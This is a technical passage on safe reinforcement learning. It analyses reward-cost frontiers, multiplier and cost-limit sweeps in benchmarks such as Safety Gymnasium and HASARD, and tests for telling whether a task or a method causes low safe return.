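Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) chose the number of seeds for their benchmark, *CRAX*, by measuring how confidence intervals narrow as seeds are added. The intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, and the team chose ten. Standard statistics predicts a similar pattern for roughly normal results, where a 95 per cent interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations either side of the average with three seeds, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten. Ten seeds at each of 25 multipliers make 250 training runs for a single task, so training speed matters. CRAX runs its simulations on graphics processors, and Tomilin and colleagues report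 that training in it is up to 200 times faster than in comparable benchmarks that run on ordinary processors.

### Varying the cost limit

Researchers can set a series of cost limits and let the algorithm adjust the multiplier to meet each one, instead of fixing the multiplier themselves. If the adjustment works, the policies' costs end up near the values of interest, and researchers don't have to guess which multiplier leads to which cost.

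Varying the cost limit worked in *HASARD*, which trained PPO-Lagrangian on the easiest level of each task with the default limit, a lower one and a higher one. The agent kept to each limit and earned less reward under tighter ones. In some tasks the reward did not change in proportion to the limit, which is consistent with a bend in the frontier, but three limits are too few to locate the bend.

*Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports a sweep in which a version of PPO-Lagrangian exceeded all three cost limits, 15, 25 and 35, on the hardest level of FormulaOne, a driving task. The return stayed at about 63.8 and the cost between 40.7 and 46.5, so the three runs amount to a single point. The paper concludes that the method offers no usable frontier over this range. With one seed and one million steps per run, it's hard to say whether the algorithm couldn't reach a lower cost or its multiplier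 hadn't grown enough. A sweep over large fixed multipliers would help distinguish these explanations.

PPO with a PID multiplier failed in the same way, though less severely, when Spoor and colleagues trained it on PointGoal1. With a cost limit of 10, it earned a return of 22.3 at a cost of 27.5, and with a limit of 25, it earned 24.7 at a cost of 30.8. Plotting return against the limit would wrongly show a return of 22.3 at a cost of 10, so the horizontal axis has to be the measured cost.

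### A sweep of eight Safety Gymnasium tasks

In a 2025 study, revised in March 2026, Spoor and colleagues trained PPO on each of eight tasks at 25 fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10, each about a fifth larger than the one before. Four of the tasks were level 1 navigation tasks for the Point robot (Circle, Goal, Button and Push), and the other four were the Velocity tasks for Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant. They used ten seeds and 35 million steps per run, and averaged return and cost over the last 5 per cent of training.

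At two cost limits per task, they also compared three ways of setting the multiplier: a fixed value chosen from the sweep, the ordinary gradient update and a PID update. That brought the total to 2,480 runs and about 57,000 hours of processor-core time, or 148 days on a 16-core machine.

Before each update, they rescaled the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, then weighted cost by λ/(1 + λ) and reward by 1/(1 + λ), where λ is the multiplier. Cost therefore gets about 9 per cent of the weight at λ = 0.1, half at λ = 1 and about 91 per cent at λ = 10, whatever units the task uses. This makes one range of multipliers suitable for all eight tasks. But it also means that the multiplier isn't an exchange rate between reward and cost, so the slope of the frontier has to be read from the plot, and the test of slopes against penalties doesn't apply.

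The curves took three broad shapes:

- On PointCircle1, return rises steeply up to a cost of about 20 and very little after that.
- On PointButton1, the slope is roughly constant.
- On Hopper, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, fairly flat to about 300, and then steep again.

Spoor and colleagues call a cost limit restrictive where the frontier is steep, because tightening the limit there greatly reduces return. The same limit can be restrictive in one task and nearly irrelevant in another. They point out that a steep slope doesn't mean the task is harder to learn.

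From these curves they recommend testing each task at several limits, at least one in a steep region and one in a flatter one.

| Task | Recommended cost limits |
|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 20, 150 |
| PointGoal1 | 15, 40 |
| PointButton1 | 50, 150 |
| PointPush1 | 10, 50 |
| Hopper Velocity | 5, 200, 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant Velocity | 5, 400 |

The list doesn't include the customary limit of 25 for any task. The paper's own comparison supports the advice to use more than one limit, since the best way to set the multiplier often changed with the limit. On PointCircle1, the fixed multiplier did best at a limit of 10 and the PID update did best at 25. The particular values are less well supported. They come from PPO's curves, and the slope on PointButton1 hardly changes, so there is little reason to prefer 50 and 150 to other values for that task.

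### A cheap limit and an expensive one

PointCircle1 and PointGoal1 show how differently the same limits can act. Each cell gives return, then cost.

| Task and limit | Fixed multiplier | Gradient update | PID update |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1, limit 10 | 43.4 / 3.9 | 42.4 / 9.6 | 41.3 / 4.1 |
| PointCircle1, limit 25 | 45.2 / 4.8 | 41.8 / 19.9 | 46.1 / 23.4 |
| PointGoal1, limit 10 | 5.8 / 8.5 | 6.6 / 9.1 | 22.3 / 27.5 |
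| PointGoal1, limit 25 | 23.8 / 25.5 | 22.8 / 25.5 | 24.7 / 30.8 |

On PointCircle1, return rises only from 43.4 to 46.1 as cost rises from 3.9 to 23.4. A designer could cut unsafe events to a sixth and lose about 6 per cent of the return. Even that loss is uncertain, because it is only about 2.4 standard errors.

On PointGoal1, the policies with gradient-updated multipliers earned a return of 6.6 at a cost of 9.1 and 22.8 at a cost of 25.5, just over the limit of 25. Over a similar range of costs, tightening the limit reduced the return by 71 per cent. The difference is about 14 standard errors, too large to attribute to the random seeds. If a safe method earned little on PointCircle1, these results would make it hard to attribute the low return to the cost limit. On PointGoal1, the limit could still explain a low return for PPO.

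### Slopes depend on units

Spoor and colleagues found steeper slopes on the Velocity tasks than on the navigation tasks. They attribute this to differences in the scales of return and cost, but still conclude that the Velocity tasks are more restrictive. Whether that conclusion is right depends on how one normalises return and cost.

On Walker2d, return rose from 2,669 at a cost of 3.0 to 3,128 at a cost of 22.6, a slope of 23 per unit of cost. The slope between the two gradient-updated results on PointGoal1 was about 1. The table compares the two slopes in three sets of units. It uses PPO's cost of 48.2 on PointGoal1 and TD3's cost of 606.5 on Walker2d, from the results of Ji and colleagues and of OmniSafe, as rough measures of cost without a limit.

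| Measure | PointGoal1 | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|
| Return gained per unit of cost | 0.98 | 23 |
| Share of return gained per unit of cost | 4.3% | 0.7% |
| Share of return gained per 1% of the unconstrained cost | 2.1% | 4.5% |

Walker2d looks more restrictive than PointGoal1 in raw units, less restrictive when return is a percentage, and more restrictive again when cost is also a percentage. The second row is the relevant comparison if a unit of cost means the same harm in both tasks. The third row is relevant if the question is how strict a limit is relative to what an unconstrained agent would do. The choice of units doesn't matter within one task, because changing them stretches the whole curve evenly and leaves its bends at the same policies.

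### Gaps between multipliers

Training with fixed multipliers can miss segments of the frontier. Where the frontier is straight, every policy along it is equally optimal at one multiplier, and training ends up at one end or the other.

An early sweep on SafeLife, a set of puzzle levels made of living cells that spread and die by fixed rules, ran into this problem. Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes agents trained with a range of penalties for side effects, meaning damage to patterns that have nothing to do with the task. In the pattern-creation task, where the agent has to fill marked squares with new cells, agents could get moderately high reward or few side effects, "but not both". The article scores each agent as

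75 × reward + 25 × (1 − length/1000) − 200 × side effects,

where length is the number of steps taken. Every agent in the sweep scored below zero, which is worse than an agent that does nothing. An overall score that bad suggests poor training as much as a hard task.

Removing patterns was much easier, and agents earned high rewards and positive scores. The penalty made little difference until it reached about 0.35. Above that, performance dropped quickly, and side effects soon fell to near zero because the agent had stopped pursuing the reward. Weights & Biases found no good compromise in between, where performance had already fallen but safety hadn't yet improved. The gap came from training with a fixed penalty, since an agent could achieve such a compromise on average by using the high-reward policy in some episodes and doing nothing in others.

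In a third task, the agent only had to reach an exit. The levels contained fragile green patterns, which the agent destroyed by walking near them, and yellow ones that recovered from any disturbance. Larger penalties reduced the damage, but the agent never learned to go through the yellow region and avoid the green one. A sweep can therefore miss a kind of behaviour no matter how many penalties it includes.

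*HASARD* reports a similar jump in Precipice Plunge, where the agent climbs down a cave and incurs cost when it falls too far. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 1.0 cut the cost from 399 to 2.3 and the reward from 442 to 197, and the sweep has no results between these two points. Raising the penalty again to 2.0 gave a reward of 203 at a cost of 1.2, which dominates the policy trained with 1.0. This pair is an exception to *HASARD*'s inference from the sweep that reducing cost requires giving up reward.

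Running more multipliers inside the gap may help fill it, as may a run with an adjustable multiplier and a cost limit in the missing range. The new runs have to match the old ones. On Armament Burden with a penalty of 1.0, *HASARD* reports a reward of 0.13 at a cost of 0.10 in its sweep, but a reward of 5.47 at a cost of 3.67 in its main results. Joining points from those two sets would produce a curve that neither set supports.

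### Smoothing and the spread over seeds

Spoor and colleagues smoothed their curves before publishing them. They chose a multiplier for each cost limit by finding where the smoothed cost curve crossed that limit, then trained policies with it. When the multiplier was chosen for a cost of 25, the actual cost was 25.5 on PointGoal1, 14.1 on PointButton1, and between 0.5 and 6.3 on PointCircle1 and all four Velocity tasks. They attribute such deviations to the smoothing.

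This casts doubt on the shape of the PointCircle1 curve, which is supposed to be steep up to a cost of about 20. In the individual results, return is already 43.4 at a cost of 3.9. Either most of the fall in return happens at even lower costs, or smoothing has spread a sharp bend over a wider range.

Averages over seeds can be misleading in a similar way. For HalfCheetah with a fixed multiplier and a target cost of 400, the average cost was 284 with a standard deviation of 428. Ten runs would give about these figures if three broke the speed limit almost all the time and seven almost never did. A random mixture of the ten policies would achieve this average, but perhaps no single policy comes close to it. On Ant, a fixed multiplier chosen for a cost of 25 gave an average return of −2,602 with a standard deviation of 6,697, so a few very poor runs probably pulled down the average. A plot of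 all ten results would show this.

A wide spread also makes an average below the limit less reassuring. The PID update on PointButton1 had an average cost of 24.9 and a standard deviation of 8.4, so about half of the runs probably exceeded the limit of 25. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

Sometimes a measured curve shows the return falling as the cost limit is relaxed. A true frontier can't do this, because any policy that meets a tighter limit also meets a looser one. With the gradient update on Ant, relaxing the limit from 25 to 400 lowered the return from 3,387 to 2,727 while the cost rose from 28 to 323. The second result therefore reflects training rather than the task, and step 4 of the procedure would remove it.

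Hopper's curve is suspect for a related reason. It gets steeper again above a cost of 300, which a concave frontier can't do. With the gradient update, Hopper's return was 1,683 at costs of both 24.5 and 358. Mixing the lower-cost policy with the fixed-multiplier policy whose return was 1,980 would give a return of about 1,930 at a cost of 358. The flat stretch in the middle of the curve is therefore probably well below what the task allows.

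### One task, several curves

The curve traced by a sweep may depend on the algorithm as well as the task. Spoor and colleagues repeated part of their study with SAC on PointCircle1, using 15 multipliers and five seeds. The SAC curve had a different shape, and PPO achieved better combinations of return and cost. Spoor and colleagues call these results preliminary, and SAC might do better with other settings. Still, if the task alone determined the curve, the two would have coincided. When several algorithms have been swept, the best estimate of the frontier comes from pooling all their policies and removing the dominated ones.

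Algorithms also differ in which setting moves them along the curve. *SHAPO* notes that the initial multiplier affects how a Lagrangian method balances performance and safety. Wagner and colleagues varied the safety bias of SB-TRPO, which is the fraction of the largest available cost reduction that each update must achieve. When they plotted reward against the share of episodes without any cost, the results for biases from 0.6 to 0.9 lay on a nearly straight line, and most other methods fell below it. The intermediate settings thus did about as well as a random mixture of the policies from the two extremes, but each produces a single policy.

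Wagner and colleagues conclude that SB-TRPO isn't overly sensitive to the safety bias, but a small change can substantially shift the balance between safety and return. On PointGoal2, with learned critics, raising the bias from 0.75 to 0.8 increased the share of cost-free episodes from 51 to 69 per cent and reduced the average return, with unsafe episodes counted as zero, from 5.0 to 1.7. The version without critics had 68 per cent and 1.6 at a bias of 0.75. Comparing the two versions only at 0.75 would therefore suggest that they offer very different trade-offs, even though the version with critics gives nearly the same results at 0.8.

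Raising the cost limit can increase one algorithm's return and reduce another's. Wagner and colleagues raised it from 0 to 15 on CarCircle2. C-TRPO's average return, again with unsafe episodes counted as zero, rose from 0.54 to 11, while its share of cost-free episodes fell from 97 to 69 per cent. TRPO-Lagrangian's return fell from 11 to 6.8, and its share of cost-free episodes fell from 81 to 44 per cent. The researchers argue that looser limits reduce safety without a matching gain in reward, which fits the TRPO-Lagrangian result but not the C-TRPO one.

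On PointGoal1, where the slope was steep, another algorithm also earned a much higher return at a similar cost. PPO's return fell to 6.6 when its cost fell to 9.1, while TD3-SGPC, from the study by Liu and colleagues, earned 23.3 at a cost of 9.6.

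## Separating limits of the task from limits of the method

TD3-SGPC's result on PointGoal1 showed that PPO's low return there was due to PPO rather than the task. Without such a result, researchers have to work out why a safe method's return is so low. The task may not allow a higher return safely, but there are at least five other possible explanations.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
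|---|---|---|
| Too little training or exploration | Train for longer, or restart from a safe policy | Return rises and cost stays within the limit |
| Weak optimisation | Change the update rule but keep the network and observations | The new rule earns more within the limit |
| Missing observations | Give the policy exact information that its sensors lack | Return rises only with the extra information |
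| Inaccurate critics | Compare the critics' estimates with measured totals, then correct them | The estimates are far off, and correcting them improves the policy |
| Unavoidable cost from the starting state | Train on cost alone | The lowest cost stays above the limit, and most of it comes in the first steps |

Several of these can be true at once. Weak optimisation is especially easy to mistake for a task limit, because it can produce a clear trade-off even when the task doesn't require one.

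### A trade-off that CPO creates

The two-decision example from Wagner and colleagues, in which CPO gets at most half the best safe return, is such a task. Let p be the probability that the agent takes action a in the starting state, which leads to a second state, and let q be the probability that it takes a again there. Reaching the second state earns a reward of 1, and taking a there incurs a cost. With discount factor γ and a positive constant κ,

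J_r = γp and J_c = κpq.

The policy with p = 1 and q = 0 has the highest return of any policy and no cost.

With a cost limit of zero, each CPO update tries to maximize return over the zero-cost policies close to the current one. Closeness is measured by the KL divergence, which compares the two policies' action probabilities and is infinite if the new policy never takes an action that the current one sometimes takes. Because p and q both start above zero, no zero-cost policy is ever close enough. Every update in this task is therefore a recovery step, which lowers the cost as far as the allowed distance permits and ignores reward.

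A recovery step can't raise p. If one did, another step could make the same change to q and leave p unchanged. That other step would stay closer to the current policy and have a lower cost, because q is still above zero. The step that raised p therefore wouldn't minimise the cost, which contradicts the definition of a recovery step.

CPO's return actually ends up below γ times the starting value of p, because lowering p also reduces the cost. For very small updates, p and q fall together along the curve

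dp/dq = γp(1 − p)/(1 − q).

If both start at 1/2 and γ is close to 1, p falls to about 1/3 by the time q reaches 0. If q starts at 0.9 instead, p ends at about 0.09. An agent that ignores cost raises p to 1 and gains nothing by changing q.

| Policy, starting from p = q = 1/2 | p | q | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that ignores cost | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5κ |
| CPO | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
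| Best safe policy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who saw only the first two results would think that safety costs two thirds of the return. In fact it costs nothing.

SB-TRPO avoids the trap because each update must achieve only a fraction of the largest available cost reduction, so the rest of the allowed change can go towards reward. At p = q = 1/2 and a safety bias of 0.75, an exact small update lowers q enough to meet the requirement and also raises p. The approximate update that Wagner and colleagues run on robots blends a pure reward step with a pure cost step. By the same calculation, it would lower p slightly at first and start raising it once q had fallen to about 0.1.

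Any positive cost limit also removes the trap. Once κpq is below the limit, CPO leaves recovery and maximises return, so p climbs towards 1. This may be why C-TRPO, which has the same kind of recovery phase, had a much higher return on CarCircle2 when the limit rose from 0 to 15. Its return under the zero limit was 0.56, at a cost of 3.9. SB-TRPO's return was 7.5 at a cost of 0.28, so the task didn't force C-TRPO's low return.

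### Opposed gradients at a single policy

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises a quantity fastest. In *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use "gradient conflict" to mean that the reward gradient g_r and the cost gradient g_c are less than 90 degrees apart, so that a small step along g_r also raises cost. This does not necessarily mean that the conflict is built into the task.

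But a gradient conflict doesn't even rule out improvement by small steps. Subtracting from g_r the part that lies along g_c leaves the direction

g_r − (⟨g_r, g_c⟩ / ‖g_c‖²) g_c,

where ⟨g_r, g_c⟩ is the inner product of the two gradients. As Fan and colleagues show, a small step in this direction raises return and leaves cost unchanged, to a first approximation, unless the gradients are parallel.

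In the two-decision task at p = q = 1/2, leaving out the constants, the reward gradient is (1, 0) and the cost gradient is (1/2, 1/2). The two gradients are 45 degrees apart, so reward and cost conflict at this policy. The formula gives the direction (1/2, −1/2), which means taking action a more often at the start and less often in the second state. Following the formula keeps pq at 1/4 until p reaches 1 and q reaches 1/4. The agent can then lower q to 0 without losing any return.

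Parallel gradients show only that small changes to this policy don't help. In the fork with a third route that earns 9 at a cost of 0.5, a policy might take that route only once in 10,000 episodes. With a softmax, the usual parameterisation for a choice between a few actions, the gradient for each action is proportional to its current probability, so the third route barely affects either gradient. Both gradients then depend almost entirely on the choice between the short and long routes, where more return always means more cost, so they are almost exactly parallel even though a better policy exists.

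If a better policy exists, an agent that can randomise over all policies can always improve slightly by following the better policy in a few episodes and its current policy in the rest. A small change to a network's weights may not reproduce that mixture. Fan and colleagues make the same distinction. Return and cost are linear in the occupancy measure, but as functions of the network's weights they can have stationary points far from the best policy.

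Wagner and colleagues measured the angles between policy updates and the reward gradient on their Car Circle task. Most CPO and C-TRPO updates were at 90 degrees or more, which suggests that both methods spent much of training in recovery. SB-TRPO's updates were mostly at 60 to 70 degrees, and they still reduced cost. SB-TRPO ended with nearly eight times CPO's return at a lower cost.

### Unused budget, cost alone and longer training

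Checking whether a policy uses its whole cost budget requires no new training. Fan and colleagues prove that in a finite, discounted task where every policy with the highest unconstrained return exceeds the cost limit, every best safe policy uses the whole budget. If a policy had budget left, mixing in a little of a higher-return policy would earn more. A low return with unused budget therefore points to a limit of the method. On CarGoal2, for example, PPO-Lagrangian earned a return of 0.59 at a cost of 16.81, with a limit of 25. Running unconstrained PPO in about 4 per cent of episodes would have used up the budget and raised the return to about 1.9. This is still far below PPO's 31.59, so unused budget explains only a small part of the gap.

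Fan and colleagues also report unused budget on PointGoal1, where two existing methods, CRPO and ESPO, settled well below the cost limit. Their own method, which pushes the cost towards the limit from either side, stayed close to it and had the highest return. Because its cost was also higher, the result doesn't show that it reached a better frontier.

The training test that needs the least compute is to drop the reward and minimise cost alone. If the resulting policy meets the limit, the limit is attainable from the starting state. If it doesn't, the cause may still be poor training. The recovery steps of CPO and C-TRPO amount to training on cost alone, so their results give an idea of the possible error. With a limit of zero, they ended on PointGoal2 with costs of about 9, far more than standing still would incur. Researchers should therefore test a motionless policy as well. It also helps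 to check when the cost arises, because a start inside a hazard produces cost in the first steps of an episode, whereas clumsy driving spreads it over the whole episode.

The next test is to train for longer, ideally until doubling the training time makes no difference. SB-TRPO, for example, kept improving in its longer Button run. But longer training helps only if the agent still explores. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that stopped exploring. They trained it with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, in a grid world called Island Navigation. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water, which ends the episode with a penalty. It explored at first, but the early penalties led it to give low values to every cell, safe or not. It ended up moving back and forth between two or three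 cells near the start until its 100 steps ran out. More of the same training would probably not have changed this behaviour.

Restarting from a safe policy can avoid this problem. Researchers can take a policy from cost-only training or another method and continue training it for reward under the original limit. If return rises and cost stays within the limit, the first run had stopped too early or gotten stuck.

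### Giving the policy more information

Mani and colleagues also trained the Island Navigation agent with an extra input, the distance from each cell to the nearest water. It then explored more widely and learned to reach the goal. The first agent could have worked out every distance from its own input, an image of the whole grid, so the extra input only made the information easier to use. This suggests that the first agent had a problem with learning rather than a lack of information.

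A test for missing observations has to supply information the policy can't compute from its sensors. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* reports such a test on Safety Gym's Push tasks. Its method, SEMDP, uses a planner to steer the robot around obstacles. The planner normally works from noisy measurements of the obstacles' positions. When it received the exact positions instead, the cost was zero in every case.

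| Task | Return with noisy positions | Return with exact positions |
|---|---|---|
| MassPush1 | 4.31 | 10.00 |
| CarPush1 | 4.57 | 5.33 |
| PointPush1 | 5.69 | 5.70 |

The Mass robot moves directly to any nearby position, so errors in sensing account for most of its mistakes. At zero cost, its frontier is at least 10 for full-state policies and at least 4.31 for policies that rely on its sensors, though a better method might still raise the second bound. Giving the Point robot exact positions made almost no difference, so something other than sensing limits its return.

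Changing the sensor can also make a trade-off look worse than it is. In tests by Mani and colleagues, CPO's return on PointGoal1 fell from 6.45 with lidar to 2.54 with a colour camera, and its cost rose. They then added a network that learns to estimate how many steps remain before the robot incurs a cost, and fed the estimate to the policy. The return with the camera rose to 8.13, higher than plain CPO's return with lidar. The estimate came from the same camera images, so plain CPO's low return with the camera was largely due to its failure to learn from those images.

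### Planners and hand-built controllers

A hand-written controller can disprove a task limit as well as a policy trained with reinforcement learning can. For example, a programmer can write one that drives straight at the goal and turns aside when the lidar detects a hazard within some distance. If it meets the return target and the cost limit over enough test episodes, it disproves the task limit.

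SEMDP is a more elaborate existence proof. A learned policy picks a nearby subgoal, and a planner finds a smooth path towards it that keeps a margin from every obstacle. If the subgoal isn't safely reachable, the path stops short. Another module drives the robot along the path. Because the planner handles safety, the learned policy only has to maximise reward. The table compares SEMDP with two constrained methods from the same study, all with a cost limit of 0. Each cell gives return, then cost.

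| Task | SEMDP | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointPush1 | 5.29 / 0.00 | 5.47 / 16.45 | 0.68 / 0.45 |
| CarPush1 | 6.47 / 0.03 | 4.40 / 30.35 | 0.45 / 1.46 |
| AntPush1 | 6.55 / 0.48 | 0.12 / 0.01 | −0.02 / 0.00 |
| PointPush2 | 3.47 / 0.08 | 2.05 / 32.63 | 0.18 / 4.20 |
| CarPush2 | 4.22 / 0.29 | 2.92 / 52.40 | 0.18 / 3.29 |

On PointPush1, SEMDP kept 97 per cent of CPO's return and incurred no cost in its test episodes, although comparing only CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian suggests a severe trade-off. On the other tasks SEMDP incurred small positive costs, so its results prove that those returns are possible at a cost limit of 1 but don't establish whether they are possible at a limit of exactly zero.

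To test whether the planner was responsible, the study replaced it with a policy that PPO-Lagrangian had trained to reach nearby goals safely. On PointPush1, the return fell to −0.87 at a cost of 24.16. The replacement policies had never learned to avoid obstacles reliably, even over these short distances. Dividing the task into subgoals was therefore not enough, and PPO-Lagrangian's training caused at least part of the original difficulty. On MassPush1, the same replacement earned a return of 14.62, well above the planner's best of 10, at a cost of 40.25. It is still not known whether any safe policy can earn 14.62 on that task.

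Unlike an ordinary policy network, SEMDP is given information about which objects are dangerous and assumes that they don't move. It also needs about 0.083 seconds per decision, nearly 500 times as long as the networks it was compared with. Its results therefore show that the task doesn't make the trade-off unavoidable, but a small, fast network might still be unable to match them. The method also worked on a real robot arm, which pushed a box to its goal in eight of ten layouts without touching a hazard. TRPO-Lagrangian was equally safe but never succeeded.

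A planner can also learn how the environment behaves. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) trains a world model, a network that predicts future observations, rewards and costs. In the planning version, the agent tries out many action sequences in this model before each move. If enough of them stay under the cost limit, it refines the ones with the highest predicted reward. Otherwise, it refines the ones with the lowest predicted cost. It then carries out the first action of the resulting plan. Huang and colleagues report nearly zero cost on various Safety-Gymnasium tasks, both from camera images and from simpler sensor readings. They attribute the poor results of ordinary Lagrangian methods at low cost limits to errors in the critics, and one version of their planner checks the limit without the cost critic.

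### Solving a small version exactly

The most laborious test is to build a simplified version of the task and solve it with the linear programme. For PointGoal, we could fix one layout and one goal, and divide the robot's position into 40 by 40 cells, its heading into 16 directions and its speed into 5 levels. With the resulting 128,000 states and nine actions, the programme has about 1.2 million variables, which is large but far more manageable than the full task.

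The grid may block a gap between two hazards even though the real robot could drive through it, or allow a turn that the robot couldn't make. To show that a target is reachable, researchers can run the grid's solution in the simulator and measure its return and cost. To show that a target is out of reach, they have to make every approximation favour the robot. For example, a cell counts as hazardous only if a hazard covers all of it, and the grid allows every move that might be possible. If each path of the real robot then has a counterpart on the grid with at least the same return and no more cost, the grid's frontier can't lie below the real one, so any target that is impossible on the grid is also impossible for the robot in that layout.

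The benchmark's cost limit applies to the average over random layouts, so a result for one layout may not hold for the whole task. Extending the result to the whole task requires a certificate that uses the same multiplier in every layout and averages the bounds.

### New methods on old tasks

Old tasks sometimes allow better results than the published ones suggested. Mani and colleagues added their estimate of how many steps remain before the agent incurs a cost to four existing algorithms. The table gives the results on PointGoal1 with a limit of 10. Costs are converted to an average per 1,000 training steps.

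| Algorithm | Return without the estimate | Return with it | Cost without it | Cost with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 6.25 | 11.63 | 16.1 | 14.9 |
| TRPO-PID | 2.96 | 7.31 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| SauteRL | 3.63 | 4.46 | 10.8 | 10.5 |
| CRPO | 7.49 | 10.49 | 15.8 | 15.1 |

Return rose and cost fell for all four algorithms, and the same happened on PointButton1. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over the five seeds, CPO's return rose by about three standard errors and its cost fell by about two. Some of the other differences are too small to be certain individually.

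*SHAPO* changes only how the algorithm updates its networks. Before each policy update, it finds a small change to the policy's weights that would make performance worse, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. In a simplified case, this enlarges the correction for rare harmful actions and reduces the one for rare good actions. It improved return, cost or both for every baseline, and the version with a PID multiplier did better at every initial multiplier tested. Changing only the policy's updates made exploration safer on PointGoal1 and PointButton1, while a similar change to only the critic's updates didn't. This suggests that the policy was poorly optimised, although some of the gain may come from tuning, since SHAPO's settings were tuned and the baselines' stayed fixed.

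Before anyone combines results from different studies into one frontier, the set-ups have to match, and these don't.

| Method | Task suite | Cost limit | Cost reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMDP | Safety Gym | 0 | Final policy, without random actions |
| Safety estimate | Safety Gym | 10 | Average over training |
| SHAPO | Safety Gym | 10 | Average over training |
| SB-TRPO | Safety Gymnasium | 0 | Last 50 training episodes |

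An average over training is a poor measure of how safe the final policy is, so the SEMDP results are better evidence about which policies exist. Both studies ran CPO, which gives a rough check on whether their set-ups are comparable. On PointPush2 with a cost limit of 0, its return was 2.05 and its cost 32.63 in the SEMDP study, compared with a return of −1.6 and a cost of 5.8 in the study by Wagner and colleagues. Because the same algorithm's results differ this much, SEMDP's return of 3.47 can't be compared directly with SB-TRPO's 0.43. A fair comparison requires running both methods in the same version of the task.

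A method that improves within one study may still fall short of the best results elsewhere. CPO with the safety estimate earned a reward of 11.63 on PointGoal1, about half of what TD3-SGPC earned, with a cost of 9.6, on Safety Gymnasium's version of the task.

### What repeated failure is worth

If none of these tests finds a better policy, then varied, strong methods have all failed to reach the target within the limit. This is evidence, but not proof, that the task makes doing so impossible.

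On AntPush1, the failure of five constrained methods could be mistaken for a limit of the task. All five kept cost below 1, but none earned a reward above 0.24, while SEMDP earned 6.55 at a cost of 0.48. The five methods had to learn walking, pushing and obstacle avoidance together, whereas SEMDP had a planner and a separately trained walking policy. Testing a sixth method that learned everything at once would probably have added little evidence about whether the task makes the trade-off unavoidable.

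The methods therefore need to differ in what could make them fail. A planner with exact obstacle positions doesn't depend on a cost critic or on noisy sensors, and a policy that starts out safe doesn't have to recover from early penalties. If they fail along with the standard algorithms, fewer causes could explain all the failures.

How much a failure lowers the probability that a suitable policy exists also depends on how likely the method was to find one. If the starting probability is again 1/2, failure by one method that would find such a policy 90 per cent of the time lowers it to about 9 per cent, whereas independent failures by five methods that would each find one only 10 per cent of the time lower it to about 37 per cent.

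Researchers can estimate these success rates by clearing the hazards from one path, so that a policy meeting both the target and the limit certainly exists, and counting how often each method finds it. If a method misses this planted path, its failure on the original task is only weak evidence that no such policy exists there. The evidence is stronger if the method nearly always finds the planted path, provided that path isn't much easier to find than a natural one would be.

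## Judging methods when return and cost conflict

Finding out whether the task or the method causes a low return takes many experiments, and people usually have to compare methods before anyone has run those experiments. The definition of the frontier already determines part of how they should compare them. If a policy π meets the cost limit d, its shortfall is R(d) − J_r(π), the best return the limit allows minus the policy's return.

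In the fork with two routes, a safe method that always takes the long route earns 4, which is 6 less than the unsafe baseline. But no policy can earn more than 5.2 within a cost limit of 1, so the method should be marked down only for the remaining 1.2. If the fork also has the third route, a policy can earn 9.11 within the same limit, and the method falls short by about 5.1. The task doesn't make that loss unavoidable, even though the baseline that earns 10 is unsafe.

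For most robot tasks nobody knows R(d), but a method's shortfall is at least the gap between its return and that of the best feasible policy found so far. On the HalfCheetah Velocity task in OmniSafe's results, TD3-Lagrangian earned 2,741 at a cost of 10.5, which is 97 per cent of the best feasible return in the same table, SAC-Lagrangian's 2,834. It is also 24 per cent of unconstrained TD3's return, but that figure mostly reflects how much TD3 gained by breaking the speed limit, which it did at 98 per cent of steps.

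### When the best safe return is known

Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeOR-Gym*, avoid the uncertainty about R(d) by using planning and scheduling problems, such as deciding when to switch power generators on and off. Most of their test cases are deterministic, so optimisation software can find the highest reward possible under all the constraints. They call a case solved to reasonable optimality if an algorithm gets within 35 per cent of that reward with a violation below 25.

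At least one algorithm satisfied both conditions in five cases. None did in the other three, which involve blending materials and scheduling production. The software's plan satisfies both conditions there, so the task can't be the reason the algorithms failed. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that small changes to an action can suddenly make a schedule infeasible, which destabilises methods that learn in small steps.

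In one case, which includes random machine failures, the software is given every failure in advance, so its reward is only an upper bound on what a policy could achieve. An algorithm that falls short of this bound may still be doing as well as possible without that information.

### Comparing return at the same cost

If two policies both meet the cost limit, the one with the higher return is better, even if the other has a lower cost. A designer who values lower cost should set a lower limit. If one policy exceeds the limit, researchers can retrain it with a stricter limit until the two policies' measured costs match, and then compare returns.

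Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*. Their method, PbCRL, learns a cost function instead of being given one. It learns from comparisons between pairs of runs and from labels that mark each run as safe or unsafe. In the robot tasks, a program generates these labels. On the Goal task, with a cost limit of 20, PbCRL earned a return of 23.41 at a cost of 18.50, while a simpler method, PPO-BT, earned 24.26 at a cost of 26.97. When Li and colleagues retrained PPO-BT with limits of 18, 15 and 10, its cost fell, but they report that its combination of return and cost was worse than PbCRL's, so its small lead in return had depended on its higher cost.

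Mixing the higher-cost policy with standing still gives a rough comparison of two methods without retraining. On PointGoal2, CUP had a return of 7.2 at a cost of 110, and SB-TRPO had a return of 2.4 at a cost of 18. An agent that ran CUP's policy in 16 per cent of episodes and stood still in the rest would have an average cost of about 18, if it started clear of the obstacles, and an average return of about 1.2. SB-TRPO's return is about twice that at the same cost.

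### One pair of policies, several rankings

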